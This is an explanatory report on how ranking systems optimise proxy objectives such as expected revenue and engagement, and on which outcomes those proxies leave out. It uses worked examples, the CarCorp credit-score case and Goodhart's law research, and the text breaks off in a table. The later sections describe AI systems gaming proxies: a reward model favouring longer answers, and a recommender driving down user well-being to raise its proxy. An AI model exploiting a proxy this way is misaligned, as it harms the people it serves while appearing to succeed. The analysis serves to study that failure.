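# Proxy objectives in automated ranking systems: expected revenue and the outcomes it leaves out

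## What does a ranking system optimise, and when is that objective a proxy?

A ranking system is software that orders items by a score. Online shops use one to order search results, advertising platforms to decide which adverts appear, social networks to arrange posts, sales departments to pick which prospective customers to ring first, and hospitals to choose which patients get a follow-up call. The order matters because people have limited time and attention. A shopper looks at the first screen of results, and a salesperson has time for perhaps ten calls a day.

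A ranking system sorts items by giving each one a number, and engineers can only use numbers that they can record or predict. They can record clicks and payments, but much of what a business and its customers care about leaves no record, such as whether a buyer will still like a sofa in a year or trusts the shop enough to come back. A *valued outcome* is anything that the organisation or the people it affects care about, whether or not it is measured. A *proxy objective* is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of a valued outcome. An *omitted outcome* is a valued outcome that has no weight in the proxy objective.

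### From candidates to an ordered list

Large catalogues hold too many items for a big model to score them all each time somebody opens a page, so most systems work in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists three: candidate generation, which cuts billions of items down to a small set; ranking, which scores that set with a heavier model; and re-ranking, which adjusts the result for business objectives such as diversity, fairness and monetisation. On the Disney+ homepage, for example, retrieval systems gather films and series for each user profile, and a ranking model then predicts an engagement score and an expected length of engagement for every title, according to *DRanker* (2026).

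The predictions come from past behaviour. Engineers take a log of earlier visits, mark each one with what the person did, and fit a model that estimates how likely the same thing is next time. The recorded quantity that the model learns to predict is the *label*. Since one model usually predicts several labels, the system must turn several predictions into a single number, the *ranking score*. Short-video services, for instance, combine expected watch time with the chances of a comment, like or share, as *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) describes. The usual method is a weighted sum:

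ranking score = (weight 1 × prediction 1) + (weight 2 × prediction 2) + …

The software sorts by this score, highest first.

In August 2026 X, the social network formerly called Twitter, published the working weights of its "For You" feed. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link, against −43.2 for pressing "Not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not a count of what other people have done. X's developers added a note to the code saying so after readers wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Suppose a viewer would like a post with probability 0.12, reply to it with probability 0.01, copy its link with probability 0.002 and report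 it with probability 0.0001. The post's score is 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.0234, or about 0.127. Despite the large weight on reports, the report term removes only 16% of the positive total, because a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the same code, counts about sixty predictions for each post and five adjustments after the sum. One adjustment multiplies the score of posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and another lowers the score of each further post by the same author. The software that places adverts can then move posts again so that adverts sit beside suitable ones. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X did not publish the systems that use its AI model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. The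 published formula is therefore the core of what X's feed optimises, but other steps also affect what viewers see. Newer designs elsewhere have simplified the stages more than the arithmetic. *Gryphon-v2* (2026), for example, replaces the whole cascade with one model but still combines that model's scores with fixed weights.

Those weights deserve more suspicion than the probabilities do, because logs can be used to check whether a predicted 1% chance of a reply came true about 1% of the time, but not how many likes a reply is worth. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, based on a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report that platforms often want the weights that would keep the most users coming back over the long run. There is no agreed way to find those weights. Experiments would have to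 be large, long and numerous, and past data mix up the effect of the weights with differences between users.

### Expected revenue

A business that sells things can dodge some of this, because money gives it a common unit. *Expected revenue* is the predicted probability of a sale, click or payment multiplied by the money it would bring. The formula takes a slightly different form in each trade:

- Adverts: bid × probability of a click
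- Shop products: probability of a purchase × price
- Sales leads: probability of closing the deal × value of the deal

Suppose an advertiser bids $2.00 a click for an advert that 1% of viewers click. Each showing brings the platform an expected 2 cents. A rival that bids $0.50 a click for an advert that 5% of viewers click brings an expected 2.5 cents, so its advert ranks first. Many auctions charge the winner less than its bid, so actual revenue is often lower than these figures. In a shop that ranks products the same way, a $200 coat with a 1% chance of a sale ranks above a $30 shirt with a 4% chance, because the coat's expected revenue is $2.00 and the shirt's is $1.20.

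Deployed ranking systems tend to add other terms to expected sales revenue. *OneRank* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the ranking score for Shopee, an online marketplace, as the probability of a click times the probability of a purchase times the price, plus a term for advert revenue and a term for relevance. The relevance term means that Shopee doesn't rank by money alone.

Whether expected revenue is a proxy depends on what the firm wants. If a firm cared only about the next payment, expected revenue would be a forecast of its goal, and the only possible problem would be a bad forecast. Expected revenue becomes a proxy once anything else matters, including the firm's own later costs.

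### Three sales leads

In an invented example, a sales team has three leads (prospective customers) and software that ranks them by expected revenue. The team later works out what each kind of customer tends to cost in refunds and support. These costs are also expected values, so they already allow for the chance that the deal never closes.

| Lead | Probability of closing if contacted | Deal value | Expected revenue | Expected later costs | What remains |
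|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | $40,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| B | 0.50 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $500 | $9,500 |
| C | 0.10 | $90,000 | $9,000 | $500 | $8,500 |

Ranked by expected revenue, the leads are in the order A, B, C. After subtracting the later costs, the order is B, C, A. If the team has time for only one call and follows the first ranking, it calls A, and the firm loses $2,500 compared with calling B. With time for two calls, the loss is $1,500. With time for all three, there is no loss because the team calls every lead regardless of rank.

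The order here is wrong because of what the score leaves out. It would still be wrong if the closing probabilities and deal values were exactly right, so a more accurate model of the same quantities would not help.

An omitted outcome changes a ranking only when it differs between items by enough to offset the gaps in their scores. If all three leads carried later costs of $5,000, the order would stay A, B, C. Lead A keeps first place until its later costs exceed B's by $2,000. A firm can therefore rank by revenue for years without trouble, then run into problems when a new kind of customer signs readily and later asks for a refund.

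The corrected figure is still a proxy. It doesn't measure whether customers were glad they bought or whether they recommend the firm to others. It also uses the chance that a sale closes if the customer is contacted, rather than how much the contact changes that chance.

### Engagement at Walmart

Where revenue data are thin or arrive late, engineers often turn to engagement, which is to say anything a user does with an item. Desai, Rokon and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Supervision for Walmart's Sponsored Search Retrieval*, built such a signal for the adverts in Walmart's product search. For each pairing of a search query with a product, they count past events and compute:

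engagement = log(1 + 1.5 × orders + 0.3 × basket additions + 0.1 × clicks + 0.01 × views)

One order therefore counts for as much as 5 basket additions, 15 clicks or 150 views. Views can still contribute more than orders if there are enough of them. A hypothetical product with 10 orders, 40 basket additions, 200 clicks and 3,000 views gets 15, 12, 20 and 30 from the four terms, so views contribute twice as much as orders. Taking the logarithm of the total then limits how far the most popular products can outscore the rest. Unlike X's weights, Walmart's apply to recorded counts, and they help train the model that gathers candidates rather than set the final order. The team chose the four weights by cross-validation, which means trying different values and keeping those that did best on held-out data.

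Desai and colleagues call engagement an imperfect proxy for relevance, because people also click on products that are popular, discounted or well photographed, and because an advert gets few clicks when the advertiser's budget runs out. They therefore count engagement only for products already rated relevant, and give it a weight of 0.15, against 0.85 for a score based mainly on relevance. In offline tests, the share of relevant products among the top 25 rose from 79.4% to 87.7%, though another model supplied the ratings where no human rating existed. In a live test, the rate at which shoppers added products to their baskets rose by 0.99%. Advert revenue rose by 0.45% and total sales by 0.37%, but neither increase was statistically significant.

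### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Engineers use measures they know are imperfect mostly because the alternatives are too expensive. Walmart collects its logs automatically, while relevance ratings need people or more models. OpenAI says it trains a model to predict human preferences, and then optimises the prediction, because having people check every answer for helpfulness or accuracy would be slow and expensive. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), researcher Ziv Epstein attributes social networks' reliance on engagement to how easy it is to measure.

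*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody uses it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, but the most quoted wording is a 1997 paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, describes Goodhart's concern as a breakdown in what one can infer about a system after its rules change. *Campbell's law*, which Manheim traces to a 1979 work by the social scientist Donald Campbell, says that once a metric is used to decide something people care about, they start to exploit it, and it comes to distort the activity it was supposed to measure. Manheim thinks Campbell probably had the idea first, despite the later date.

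Both laws describe observed tendencies. Neither gives a rate or a threshold beyond which a measure fails, and several mechanisms can produce the drift. The laws also don't cover every problem with proxies. The score that put Lead A at the top of the list omitted a cost from the start, although nobody gamed it and no relationship broke down. In Manheim's school example of the same fault, reading and arithmetic each make up half of the measured results, so science, art and physical education make up 0%.

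### Four levels of objective

People often say that a company "maximises engagement" or "maximises revenue", and Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can mean four different things. The *topline objective*, at the highest level, is a total that a team or the whole company takes as its goal, such as revenue or the number of daily users. A team's result on the *holdback objective* is the difference, over six to twelve months, between users who received its new features and a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group that stayed on the old system. Teams use the *launch objective* to decide whether a single feature goes live, usually after an experiment of one or two weeks. The *value function objective*, at the lowest level, is the ranking function itself, with its predicted clicks and its weights.

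A proxy can fail in a different way at each of these levels. The ranking function can leave out a cost, as the lead score did. A launch experiment can end too soon. Cunningham and colleagues repeat YouTube's account of lowering the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout. A team that judged the change on two weeks of watch time might well have dropped it.

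A holdback comparison runs for longer, but it compares viewers with other viewers, so it can miss what a change does to the people who make the posts, since they serve both groups. Flaws in the topline objective are the hardest to detect, because everything below it is judged against it. A count of daily users includes people who wish they had not opened the app, and if that count is the company's goal, every experiment that raises it looks like a success.

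Fixing the objective at one level can leave the others unchanged. If the sales team subtracted refund and support costs from its lead score but kept paying bonuses on the value of signed contracts, a salesperson on that bonus would still call lead A first.

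## How does a business goal become a number, and which outcomes are lost?

When a manager asks for better leads or happier customers, a team has to turn the request into a quantity that exists in a database. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows one team that tried this in 2017 and failed. One of the researchers spent six months as a data scientist inside a large American e-commerce and media company, and the study draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. The paper uses pseudonyms for everyone involved.

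### CarCorp and the score of 500

CarCorp, a subsidiary of that company, collects details from people who want to finance a car but have low credit scores (roughly 300 to 600 out of 850) or little credit history. It sells these details to car dealers as leads. The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so dealers would keep buying them.

The staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some judged a lead by salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But they agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they settled on *financeability*, the likelihood that the person could get a car loan through the dealer. Each dealer approves people by its own rules, so the task became predicting which dealer would finance which lead.

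To match leads to dealers, the data scientists needed records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp handled close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers reported which ones they had approved, because they gained little by doing so. The data scientists said they could not do the matching with so few records. They advised CarCorp to start collecting more, and in the meantime both teams looked for a substitute in the data they had.

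Credit scores were the obvious candidate because dealers rely on them heavily. US law barred CarCorp from getting a person's exact score from a credit bureau without that person's consent, and people had no reason to consent because CarCorp doesn't lend money. Some partner companies supplied score ranges, such as 476–525, for about 10% of leads. CarCorp could predict financeability better for those leads, so the team set out to predict the range for the other 90%.

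The partners' ranges didn't line up. One used 476–525 and 526–575, another 451–500 and 501–550. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts came up with a shortcut. Market research and trade wisdom suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval, so the model would only need to sort people into two groups. By this point the goal had passed through four translations:

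lead quality → financeability → dealers' decisions → credit score → credit score above 500

The last step simplified the labels, but the model still performed poorly. Many leads fell in the 476–525 range, which straddles the threshold, and these were the people CarCorp most needed to sort correctly. For them, the model did slightly better than a coin flip at best. Adding free tax data by postal area didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but couldn't tell beforehand whether the data would help, and decided against it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

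The data scientist blamed the data, while a business analyst said the difficulty lay in the population, because people with good credit tend to look alike but people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that no form captures. His explanation was about sorting people around a score of 500. Nobody had shown that predicting *lead quality* was impossible, but the team had run out of other ways to formulate the problem.

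The last proxy in a chain can track the original goal poorly even if each link looks reasonable. Suppose each quantity in a chain has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, and the errors at each link are unrelated. After four links, the correlation between the first quantity and the last is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. These figures are invented, and CarCorp could not calculate its own because nobody had measured lead quality.

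The choice of target would also have changed who got a loan. If the target had been dealers' decisions, CarCorp would have sent each lead to the dealer most likely to finance it, so somebody with a score of 480 would still have had a chance. CarCorp would have dropped that person under a threshold target, even if some dealers had financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that the first target was fairer, because a model that copies dealers' past decisions also copies their prejudices, while a score threshold might push dealers to consider people they used to turn away. Neither target measured whether the borrower could afford the repayments.

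This is one project at one company, and it never went live, so it can't show that a bad target harmed anyone. It is better evidence of how teams choose targets. At each step the CarCorp staff had a sensible practical reason for their choice, such as missing records, a legal limit or the price of a dataset. They never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice. The researchers say they saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company.

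### Hiring by predicted sales

The same two researchers give a simpler example. An employer wants personable salespeople, but would have to define and measure that quality. Sales figures are much easier to monitor, so the employer defines a good employee as one with high sales and trains a model to predict each applicant's future sales. That target leaves out whether the person misleads customers or helps colleagues. It can also favour one group of applicants over another, and a different target might have served the business equally well with a smaller gap between groups.

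Turning a goal into a prediction target seems to be hard even for people trained in machine learning. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) reports a classroom exercise with 37 students who had all taken at least one machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture, teams had half an hour to choose a field and describe a prediction task and the harm it might do. The finance team proposed to assess creditworthiness, which is not a well-defined target. In the organ transplant team, some students described the task as deciding who *should* receive an organ and others as predicting who *would* receive one. Hospital records only provide data for the second task. The exercise is thin evidence about professionals, although the researchers say it fits their experience with people who build such systems for public policy.

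### Outcomes missing from the firm's records

CarCorp's staff knew what they wanted to predict but lacked the data. Data can be missing for several reasons, and the reason determines what a firm would have to collect.

Some outcomes happen too late to be much help in ranking. CarCorp ultimately wanted dealers to renew their contracts, but a dealer decides that long after buying any particular lead. Similarly, a firm that sells yearly software subscriptions and wants to rank leads by whether they will renew can learn only from customers who signed up at least a year ago, perhaps at a different price and for a different product. It needs records that link each sale to the same customer's later renewals, refunds and support calls, including for customers who have left. Even such records wouldn't fully solve CarCorp's problem, because when a dealer buys 400 leads and then cancels, CarCorp can't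 tell which leads disappointed the dealer.

Other outcomes are differences, which no single record contains. A shop cares about the *incremental effect* of an action, which is the difference it makes to an outcome compared with not acting. *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* (Jannach and Bauer, 2020) points out that a shop gains little from perfectly predicting that a customer wants a product if the customer would have bought it anyway. The shop may even lose, because the recommendation takes the place of one for something else the customer might have bought.

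Suppose a shop can email one of two customers about a $50 coffee grinder:

| Customer | Chance of buying if emailed | Chance of buying if not | Expected revenue if emailed | Incremental revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60 | 0.58 | $30 | $1 |
| Ben | 0.10 | 0.02 | $5 | $4 |

Ranking by expected revenue puts Ana first by a wide margin, but emailing Ben would bring in four times as much extra money as emailing her. The shop can't both email and not email Ana on the same day, so its sales log will never show what she would have spent under the other choice. To estimate how much extra money the emails bring in, the shop has to withhold them from randomly chosen customers and compare their spending with that of customers who received them.

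A firm also knows little about people who never become its customers. The journalist Matthew Quirk, whom Passi and Barocas quote, described how a college might divide a $20,000 scholarship, enough to cover a poor student's full tuition at some colleges, into $5,000 offers to four wealthier applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so the college collects $240,000 over four years. The poor student who needed the whole scholarship doesn't appear in that sum. To count what happened to such students, the college would need to know where they enrolled, how much they borrowed and whether they graduated. Other colleges and lenders hold those records, and the college has no commercial reason to pay for them.

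Rare disasters are also missing, but because a firm's own history is usually too short to contain one. For example, a marketplace might sell a $30 battery charger. If one charger in 10,000 starts a fire, and the average fire does $500,000 of damage, the expected damage per sale is $50, more than the charger's price. Yet there is about a 37% chance that the first 10,000 sales cause no fires, and until one happens the charger looks like an ordinary product with good margins. To estimate the risk, the marketplace would need to pool records from many sellers and years, and add insurance claims, safety recalls, laboratory tests and complaints about overheating.

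Paying people to search the records for rare events, such as fraud or defects, helps less than one might expect, because people miss a larger share of cases when those cases seldom appear. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studies this *prevalence effect*. A model trained on these people's labels can learn to miss such cases too.

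### Outcomes that the records distort

Firms have plenty of data on what customers do, but much less on how customers feel about it. Someone who reads a news article with interest and someone who opens it out of boredom and regrets it may leave identical logs. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that recommender systems (software that suggests items to people) predict clicks, while their designers hope to identify preferences, and people sometimes click mindlessly. They see the same gap in expert work. A model trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns what the radiologists decided in the moment, but the hospital would prefer the judgement they would reach on reflection. A publisher could ask a random sample of readers a day later whether they were glad they had read the article, and check whether the readers who don't reply differ from those who do. A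 hospital could have radiologists re-read some scans with more time.

Sometimes a firm records the right event, but more completely for some customers than for others. Suppose a broadband company sends technicians first to the areas with the most complaints. In each of two areas, 10% of connections are faulty. Half of the affected customers in the first area complain, but only a fifth do in the second, where many people struggle with the language of the complaint form. The company sees apparent fault rates of 5% and 2%, so a model trained on complaints will rank the first area higher. This is *label bias*, error caused by a systematic difference between the label and the valued outcome.

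Collecting more complaints would not remove this error. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many cases, but more complaints would reproduce the same gap between the areas. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that researchers have paid less attention to errors in labels than to errors in a model's inputs, perhaps because they often assume that label errors are random. Existing research suggests that label errors are not random in several fields, including criminal justice, where arrests record some people's crimes more often than others'. The usual test of a model doesn't catch the problem either, because, as Passi and Barocas explain, the test data normally come from the same process as the training data. To detect it, the broadband company would have to send technicians to a random sample of homes in both areas, whether or not anyone had complained.

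Outcomes are hardest to measure when people define them differently. A traveller on a hotel booking site wants a fair price and a central location. A hotel chain wants the site to recommend its hotels even when the match is imperfect, especially if it has empty rooms. The site earns a commission, so it has a reason to promote the hotels that pay most, but it also needs guests and hotels to come back. Jannach and Bauer use this case to show that a "relevant" hotel depends on whose purpose the list is meant to serve.

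Firms often try to avoid a disagreement by labelling facts. A marketplace that wants to demote listings with misleading photographs might ask its labellers whether each photograph has been edited. But a buyer may not mind corrected lighting and may feel cheated by an unedited photograph taken from a flattering angle. *Judging facts, judging norms* distinguishes a system that predicts factual evidence from one that predicts how people would judge that evidence, and finds that designers tend to assume the first can replace the second. To build the second, the marketplace would need to ask several buyers and sellers whether each listing misled them, and keep their separate answers instead of an average. Those answers would show how far people disagree, but someone at the marketplace would still have to decide whose view counts.

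### Omitted payoff bias

A missing outcome can also distort a comparison between software and the people it might replace. *Omitted payoff bias* is the error of scoring both on a single outcome when the people were also pursuing others. The term comes from research on bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. An analyst can compare the judge's choices with those of a model that predicts crime. If the judge also cares about another outcome, such as racial disparity in who goes to jail, the judge may accept somewhat more crime to reduce that disparity. The model makes no such tradeoff, so scoring both on crime alone overstates the model's advantage.

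Software that ranks sales leads by expected revenue can leave out the cost of supporting customers after the sale. Suppose experienced salespeople choose ten leads that bring in $100,000, while the software's ten would bring in $120,000, or 20% more. The salespeople avoided customers who need a lot of help after the sale, so their ten cost $5,000 to support, while the software's ten would cost $30,000. After support costs, the salespeople's leads bring in $95,000 and the software's would bring in $90,000.

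People can abuse this argument, since anyone outperformed by a model can claim to have been pursuing a better goal. The remedy is to name the likely goals and measure how well each is met. The bail study did this in simulations and found that using the model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The sales manager could check whether the salespeople's customers cost less to support. If they don't, the revenue comparison stands until someone suggests another goal that can be checked.

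With omitted payoff bias, the measured outcome may be a good measure of one goal among several. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes a different fault, in which the measured quantity (A) is a poor proxy for the goal itself (B). CarCorp predicted credit scores while hoping for customers whom dealers would finance. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's own examples come from health care and include an algorithm that ranked patients by future costs, which Mullainathan (2021) describes as having optimised the objective it was given. They argue that a model trained on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias on a large scale, and that this form of bias is harder to detect than others. One reason is that the model may predict A very well, so checking its accuracy does not reveal how poorly A represents B.

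### Does recommender research measure what is easy?

Academic researchers, like firms, are tempted to base decisions only on numbers, especially numbers that are easy to get. Jannach and Bauer call this mistake the *McNamara fallacy* and argue that their own field makes it. The name refers to Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary whom critics accuse of relying too heavily on such numbers during the Vietnam War.

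In the field's standard experiment, a researcher hides some of the ratings that users gave to items and tests how well an algorithm predicts them. A common score is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and hidden ratings. If the hidden ratings are 4 and 2 and the algorithm predicts 3 for both, the error is 1. Any laboratory can easily repeat the test, and it works equally well for films and shoes. But the test doesn't measure whether a recommendation helped anyone or whether the person would have found the item unaided.

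The two researchers reviewed 117 papers on recommender systems from two large AI conferences in 2018 and 2019. Over 92% of the papers relied entirely on offline experiments, with no live trial or study of real users. At the field's own conference, ACM RecSys, almost three in four did. The researchers also cite several studies, including one from Netflix, in which offline results poorly predicted how well an algorithm worked in practice.

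Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, think little has changed. They cite a review of papers about evaluation from 2017 to 2022, where one might expect the most care. Of those papers, 32% used a single metric and more than 70% used three or fewer. They also object to the popular task of predicting a user's next click, because an algorithm scores well by recommending what the user already found and gets no credit for something better the user never saw.

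Both papers count what academics publish, so they provide little evidence about what companies do. Companies can run live experiments, and Jannach and Bauer accept that complex models have worked well at firms such as YouTube. But outsiders can seldom check companies' reports of such successes, because the reports tend to give few details about what the new model was compared with or how large the improvement was.

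The habit extends beyond recommender systems. *Toward a taxonomy of trust for probabilistic machine learning* observes that many methods fall back on simple measures of error when the real consequences of a mistake are hard to quantify. In its example from economics, researchers often judge microcredit by its average effect because standard methods produce an average, although the share of borrowers who benefit might be more informative. Suppose one borrower in ten gains $1,000 and the other nine lose $50 each. The average effect is a gain of $55, even though 90% of borrowers lose money.

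### The case for a measurable target

None of this shows that firms would do better without explicit targets. A salesperson who picks leads by instinct also has a target, but nobody else can examine it, and the salesperson may not be able to describe it. Once CarCorp's staff wrote down "above 500", anybody at the company could ask how many people the rule would exclude and whether dealers had financed such people before.

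Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues model how a government might regulate algorithms. They find that, under certain conditions, algorithms reduce discrimination compared with a world in which people make all the decisions. The result is theoretical, and they present it partly as a baseline that asks anyone who expects the opposite to identify which assumption fails.

Black and colleagues describe a case in which outsiders inspected a model. In 2020 the consumer finance firm Upstart agreed to an investigation of its lending model with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax. The NAACP was worried about the model's use of applicants' education, including which college they had attended. The investigators found a legally relevant gap between the model's selection rates for Black and white applicants. They then built versions of the model with different combinations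 of inputs and measured the gap for each, a test nobody could have run on a loan officer. One version had a smaller gap but predicted less well.

The search took so long that Upstart replaced the model before it was finished. The search also covered only the model's inputs, and Black and colleagues suspect that the investigators might have found a better model sooner if they had examined the other choices behind it, including what it predicts. For example, however often an auditor reruns a lending model that predicts repayment, its records won't show which borrowers skipped meals to keep up with the payments.

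## Why can optimising a proxy harder reduce what it leaves out?

The sales team's lead score cost the firm money because it left out later costs, but nothing in that example would have made the loss grow. Other omissions do more harm as *optimisation pressure* rises, meaning how hard a system, or the people around it, search for options that score highly on the proxy. A shop raises the pressure when it picks its top ten products from a million instead of a thousand, or when it lets software write new adverts instead of choosing among old ones. Whether more pressure helps or harms the omitted outcome depends on why the proxy was related to that outcome.

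### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. It describes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the *regressional* mechanism, selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a new product has sold twice in 10 views and an established product 150 times in 1,000. Their sales rates are 20% and 15%, so the new product ranks first. But a product that really sells to 5% of viewers has about a 9% chance of selling at least twice in its first 10 views. A shop that adds 5,000 such products will have about 430 that look this good by luck.

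In the *extremal* mechanism, selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship. A hotel site might find that guests are happier in rooms that cost a little less than others nearby. If it then sorts by discount, the top result could be a room that is 85% off because builders are drilling next door. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. The site may have fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, or extreme discounts may have a different cause from ordinary ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

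*Causal* failure happens when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Suppose visitors to an online shop who open many product pages spend more, because people who intend to buy look around first. The shop then starts to rank products higher if their search results show so little detail that visitors have to open the page. Visitors open more pages but don't spend more, because their intention to buy hasn't changed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained to predict quality may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its predictions then produces longer answers that are no better.

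The *adversarial* mechanism involves other people with goals of their own, such as sellers who buy fake reviews.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of this classification, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that the regressional mechanism doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because regressional error alone often does no harm.

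### Selection from a noisy score

Suppose each product has a proxy score and a true value, both standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, so each follows a bell curve and the average value rises linearly with the score. The shop selects the top 1% of products by proxy score, which are those scoring above 2.33.

The average score in that group is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share selected: 0.0267 / 0.01, or 2.67. The average value is 0.6 times as much, or 1.60. The same calculation for other shares gives:

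| Share selected by proxy | Average proxy | Average value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.02 | 1.35 |

On average, the chosen products are worth less than their scores, and the gap grows as the shop becomes more selective. But their average value still goes up in every row, compared with 0 for a random choice, so the shop does best by being as selective as it can.

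The manager can make the scores accurate on average by multiplying them all by 0.6, but this doesn't change the order. The order would change if some scores were noisier than others, like the score of the new product with only 10 views, because the shop should then pull the noisier scores further towards the average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern *benign*. They write the proxy as the goal plus an error and study what happens to the goal as the required score rises without limit. If the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected items falls towards zero, but the average goal keeps rising. The average rises even without their condition on the variances, because for jointly normal quantities a positive correlation between proxy and goal before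 selection is enough. In the table, the average value still rises although the error varies more than the value if the two are independent.

A weak correlation between the proxy and the outcome among the top-ranked items does not prove that the proxy has failed. These items have similar scores, and the small differences between them are mostly noise, even when the group as a whole is excellent.

### Rare but enormous errors

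The result changes if a few errors are enormous. Suppose the shop has 10,000 products that follow the pattern in the table, except that ten have prices missing the decimal point. A $30 kettle appears in the database at $3,000, so its expected revenue puts it at the top of the list. The ten products are otherwise ordinary, with an average value of 0.

The top 100 then consists of these ten and the 90 best-scoring products with correct prices. Its average value is about 1.46, a little below the 1.60 in the table. The top ten contains only mispriced products, so its average value is 0, the same as for a random choice. The shop loses the whole benefit of ranking by narrowing its selection from 100 products to ten. If the missing decimal points came from careless sellers whose products were also bad, the top ten would be worse than a random choice.

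El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the effect of optimising a proxy harder depends largely on the *tail* of its error, which is how quickly large errors become rare. They become rare much more slowly under a power law than under a bell curve. If the error has a thicker tail than the goal, the highest scores come mainly from errors, and the proxy can be negatively correlated with the goal among the top-scoring items.

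The two papers define weak and strong Goodhart's law differently. For El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the law is *weak* when the correlation between proxy and goal among top-scoring items is near zero, and *strong* when it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the average value of the goal instead. In their weak form, this average stays below some level short of its maximum, however hard one selects, and in their strong form it falls to its minimum. The misplaced decimal points fit their weak form. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case, in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, as with the careless sellers. In that case a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster, so one can't predict the effect of selection from the tail's thickness without also knowing how the errors relate to the goal.

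El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. If the correlation between the proxy and the goal is ρ, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the smallest safe share is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. At 0.6 the formula gives 133%, which would rule out selecting at all, yet the shop with the missing decimal points gained a great deal by taking its top 100. The rule is better read as a warning about small top groups than as a limit for every proxy.

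It is unclear how common such errors are in working systems, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies to find out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback makes the errors more likely when a system changes the people it serves. In their simple simulation, recommendations that alter a user's preferences are enough to produce the strong form. Engineers who test an algorithm on a fixed set of old data would miss this effect, because the data doesn't show how users would respond to new recommendations.

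### Outcomes that compete for one resource

No item in these examples became worse because the shop ranked it highly. But a system can do direct damage when it can raise its score by making an omitted outcome worse, because optimising harder then produces more of these trade-offs.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model how optimising a proxy can reduce what it leaves out. In their model, the world has several attributes that a designer cares about. The designer's *utility*, a number that measures how good the situation is, rises with each attribute. A resource limit prevents the attributes from all rising forever, and each has a minimum value. The designer gives the software a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the software changes the world step by step to raise that proxy as far as the resource limit allows.

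Their example is a content recommendation service whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality (meaningful interactions), content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

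As an illustration, suppose the service starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best overall | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
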